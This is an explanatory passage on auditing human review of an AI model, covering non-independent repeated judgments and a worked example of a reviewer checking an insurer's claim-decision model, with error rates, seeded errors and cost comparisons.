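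Repeated judgments of one case don't count as separate cases. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of using AI to find planted defects in code, running each method three times on each of eight cases. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating the runs as independent trials gave a p-value of 0.017 for the difference, which most researchers would call significant. Accounting for the fact that there were only eight cases raised it to 0.0625. Similarly, showing the same 20 seeded errors to five reviewers gives 100 judgments but only 20 errors, and if those errors happen to be easy, adding reviewers won't correct for that.

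### An audit of one reviewer

Ruth reviews the decisions of an insurer's model, which labels each claim "pay" or "refuse". She approves 93% of the decisions. This reassures her manager, because earlier checks suggested that the model is wrong about 10% of the time and Ruth seems to be rejecting nearly that share.

For three months, the insurer sends her 1,200 randomly chosen claims without the model's answer and another 1,200 with it. It also spreads 120 seeded errors over 4,000 other claims. Two senior colleagues, who see neither answer, then establish the right decision for both samples using repair reports and calls to claimants. The model was wrong on 120 claims in each sample. (In a real audit, the two numbers would differ a little.)

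| | Ruth works unaided | Ruth sees the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model when it is right | 972 of 1,080 (90%) | 1,048 of 1,080 (97%) |
| Agrees with the model when it is wrong | 42 of 120 (35%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Likelihood ratio of her agreement | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Wrong answers among those she agrees with | 4.1% | 5.9% |

Her manager's reassuring figure means little. In ordinary review, Ruth rejected 86 answers, 32 of which were correct, and approved 66 wrong ones. Her approvals still have some value, since 5.9% of the answers she approved were wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

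Working unaided, Ruth erred on 10% of the claims that the model got right, and the rate was about the same whether a claim deserved payment or refusal. If her errors were independent of the model's, she would also have erred on about 10% of the claims it got wrong. She erred on 35% of them, so her errors were correlated with the model's even before she saw its answers. Seeing the model's answer raised her error rate on claims it got wrong by another 20 points. With 120 wrong answers in each sample, the plausible range for this increase is about 8 to 32 points, so seeing the answer almost certainly does some harm, but the amount is uncertain.

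The seeded errors help to explain the other part.

| Kind of error | Model's own errors that Ruth missed | Seeded errors that Ruth missed | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and policy limits | 6 of 30 (20%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 1.1 |
| Exclusions | 60 of 90 (67%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.1 |
| All | 66 of 120 (55%) | 30 of 120 (25%) | 2.2 |

Within each kind of error, Ruth misses the model's errors about as often as the seeded ones. This suggests that the overall ratio is 2.2 because she has trouble with exclusions, the clauses that list what a policy doesn't cover, and three quarters of the model's errors involve them. Sending those claims to a specialist might help, but switching to another model that struggles with exclusions wouldn't. On other claims, Ruth misses only a fifth of the model's errors, and if she approves 97% of correct answers there too, her approval has a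 likelihood ratio of nearly 5. The insurer should seed more exclusion errors before relying on this explanation, because with only 20 of them, her true miss rate on exclusions could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

It must also decide whether Ruth should keep seeing the model's answers. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $200, and that every disagreement goes to a senior colleague who resolves it correctly for $15. In ordinary review, Ruth prevents 45 errors per 1,000 claims and sends 72 claims to her colleague, which saves about $7,900 net. If she worked unaided and a computer compared her answers with the model's, she would prevent 65 errors and send 155 claims to her colleague, saving about $10,700. Unaided review therefore saves $2.75 more per claim, and is the better choice unless the extra time costs more than that.

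The insurer can count Ruth's approval as weak evidence that a decision is right, but not as an independent second opinion. It should have her judge claims before she sees the model's answers, if the cost allows. It should also give the exclusions to somebody else. When it updates the model, it will have to repeat the audit, because the new version may make different mistakes, and Ruth may be better or worse at catching them.
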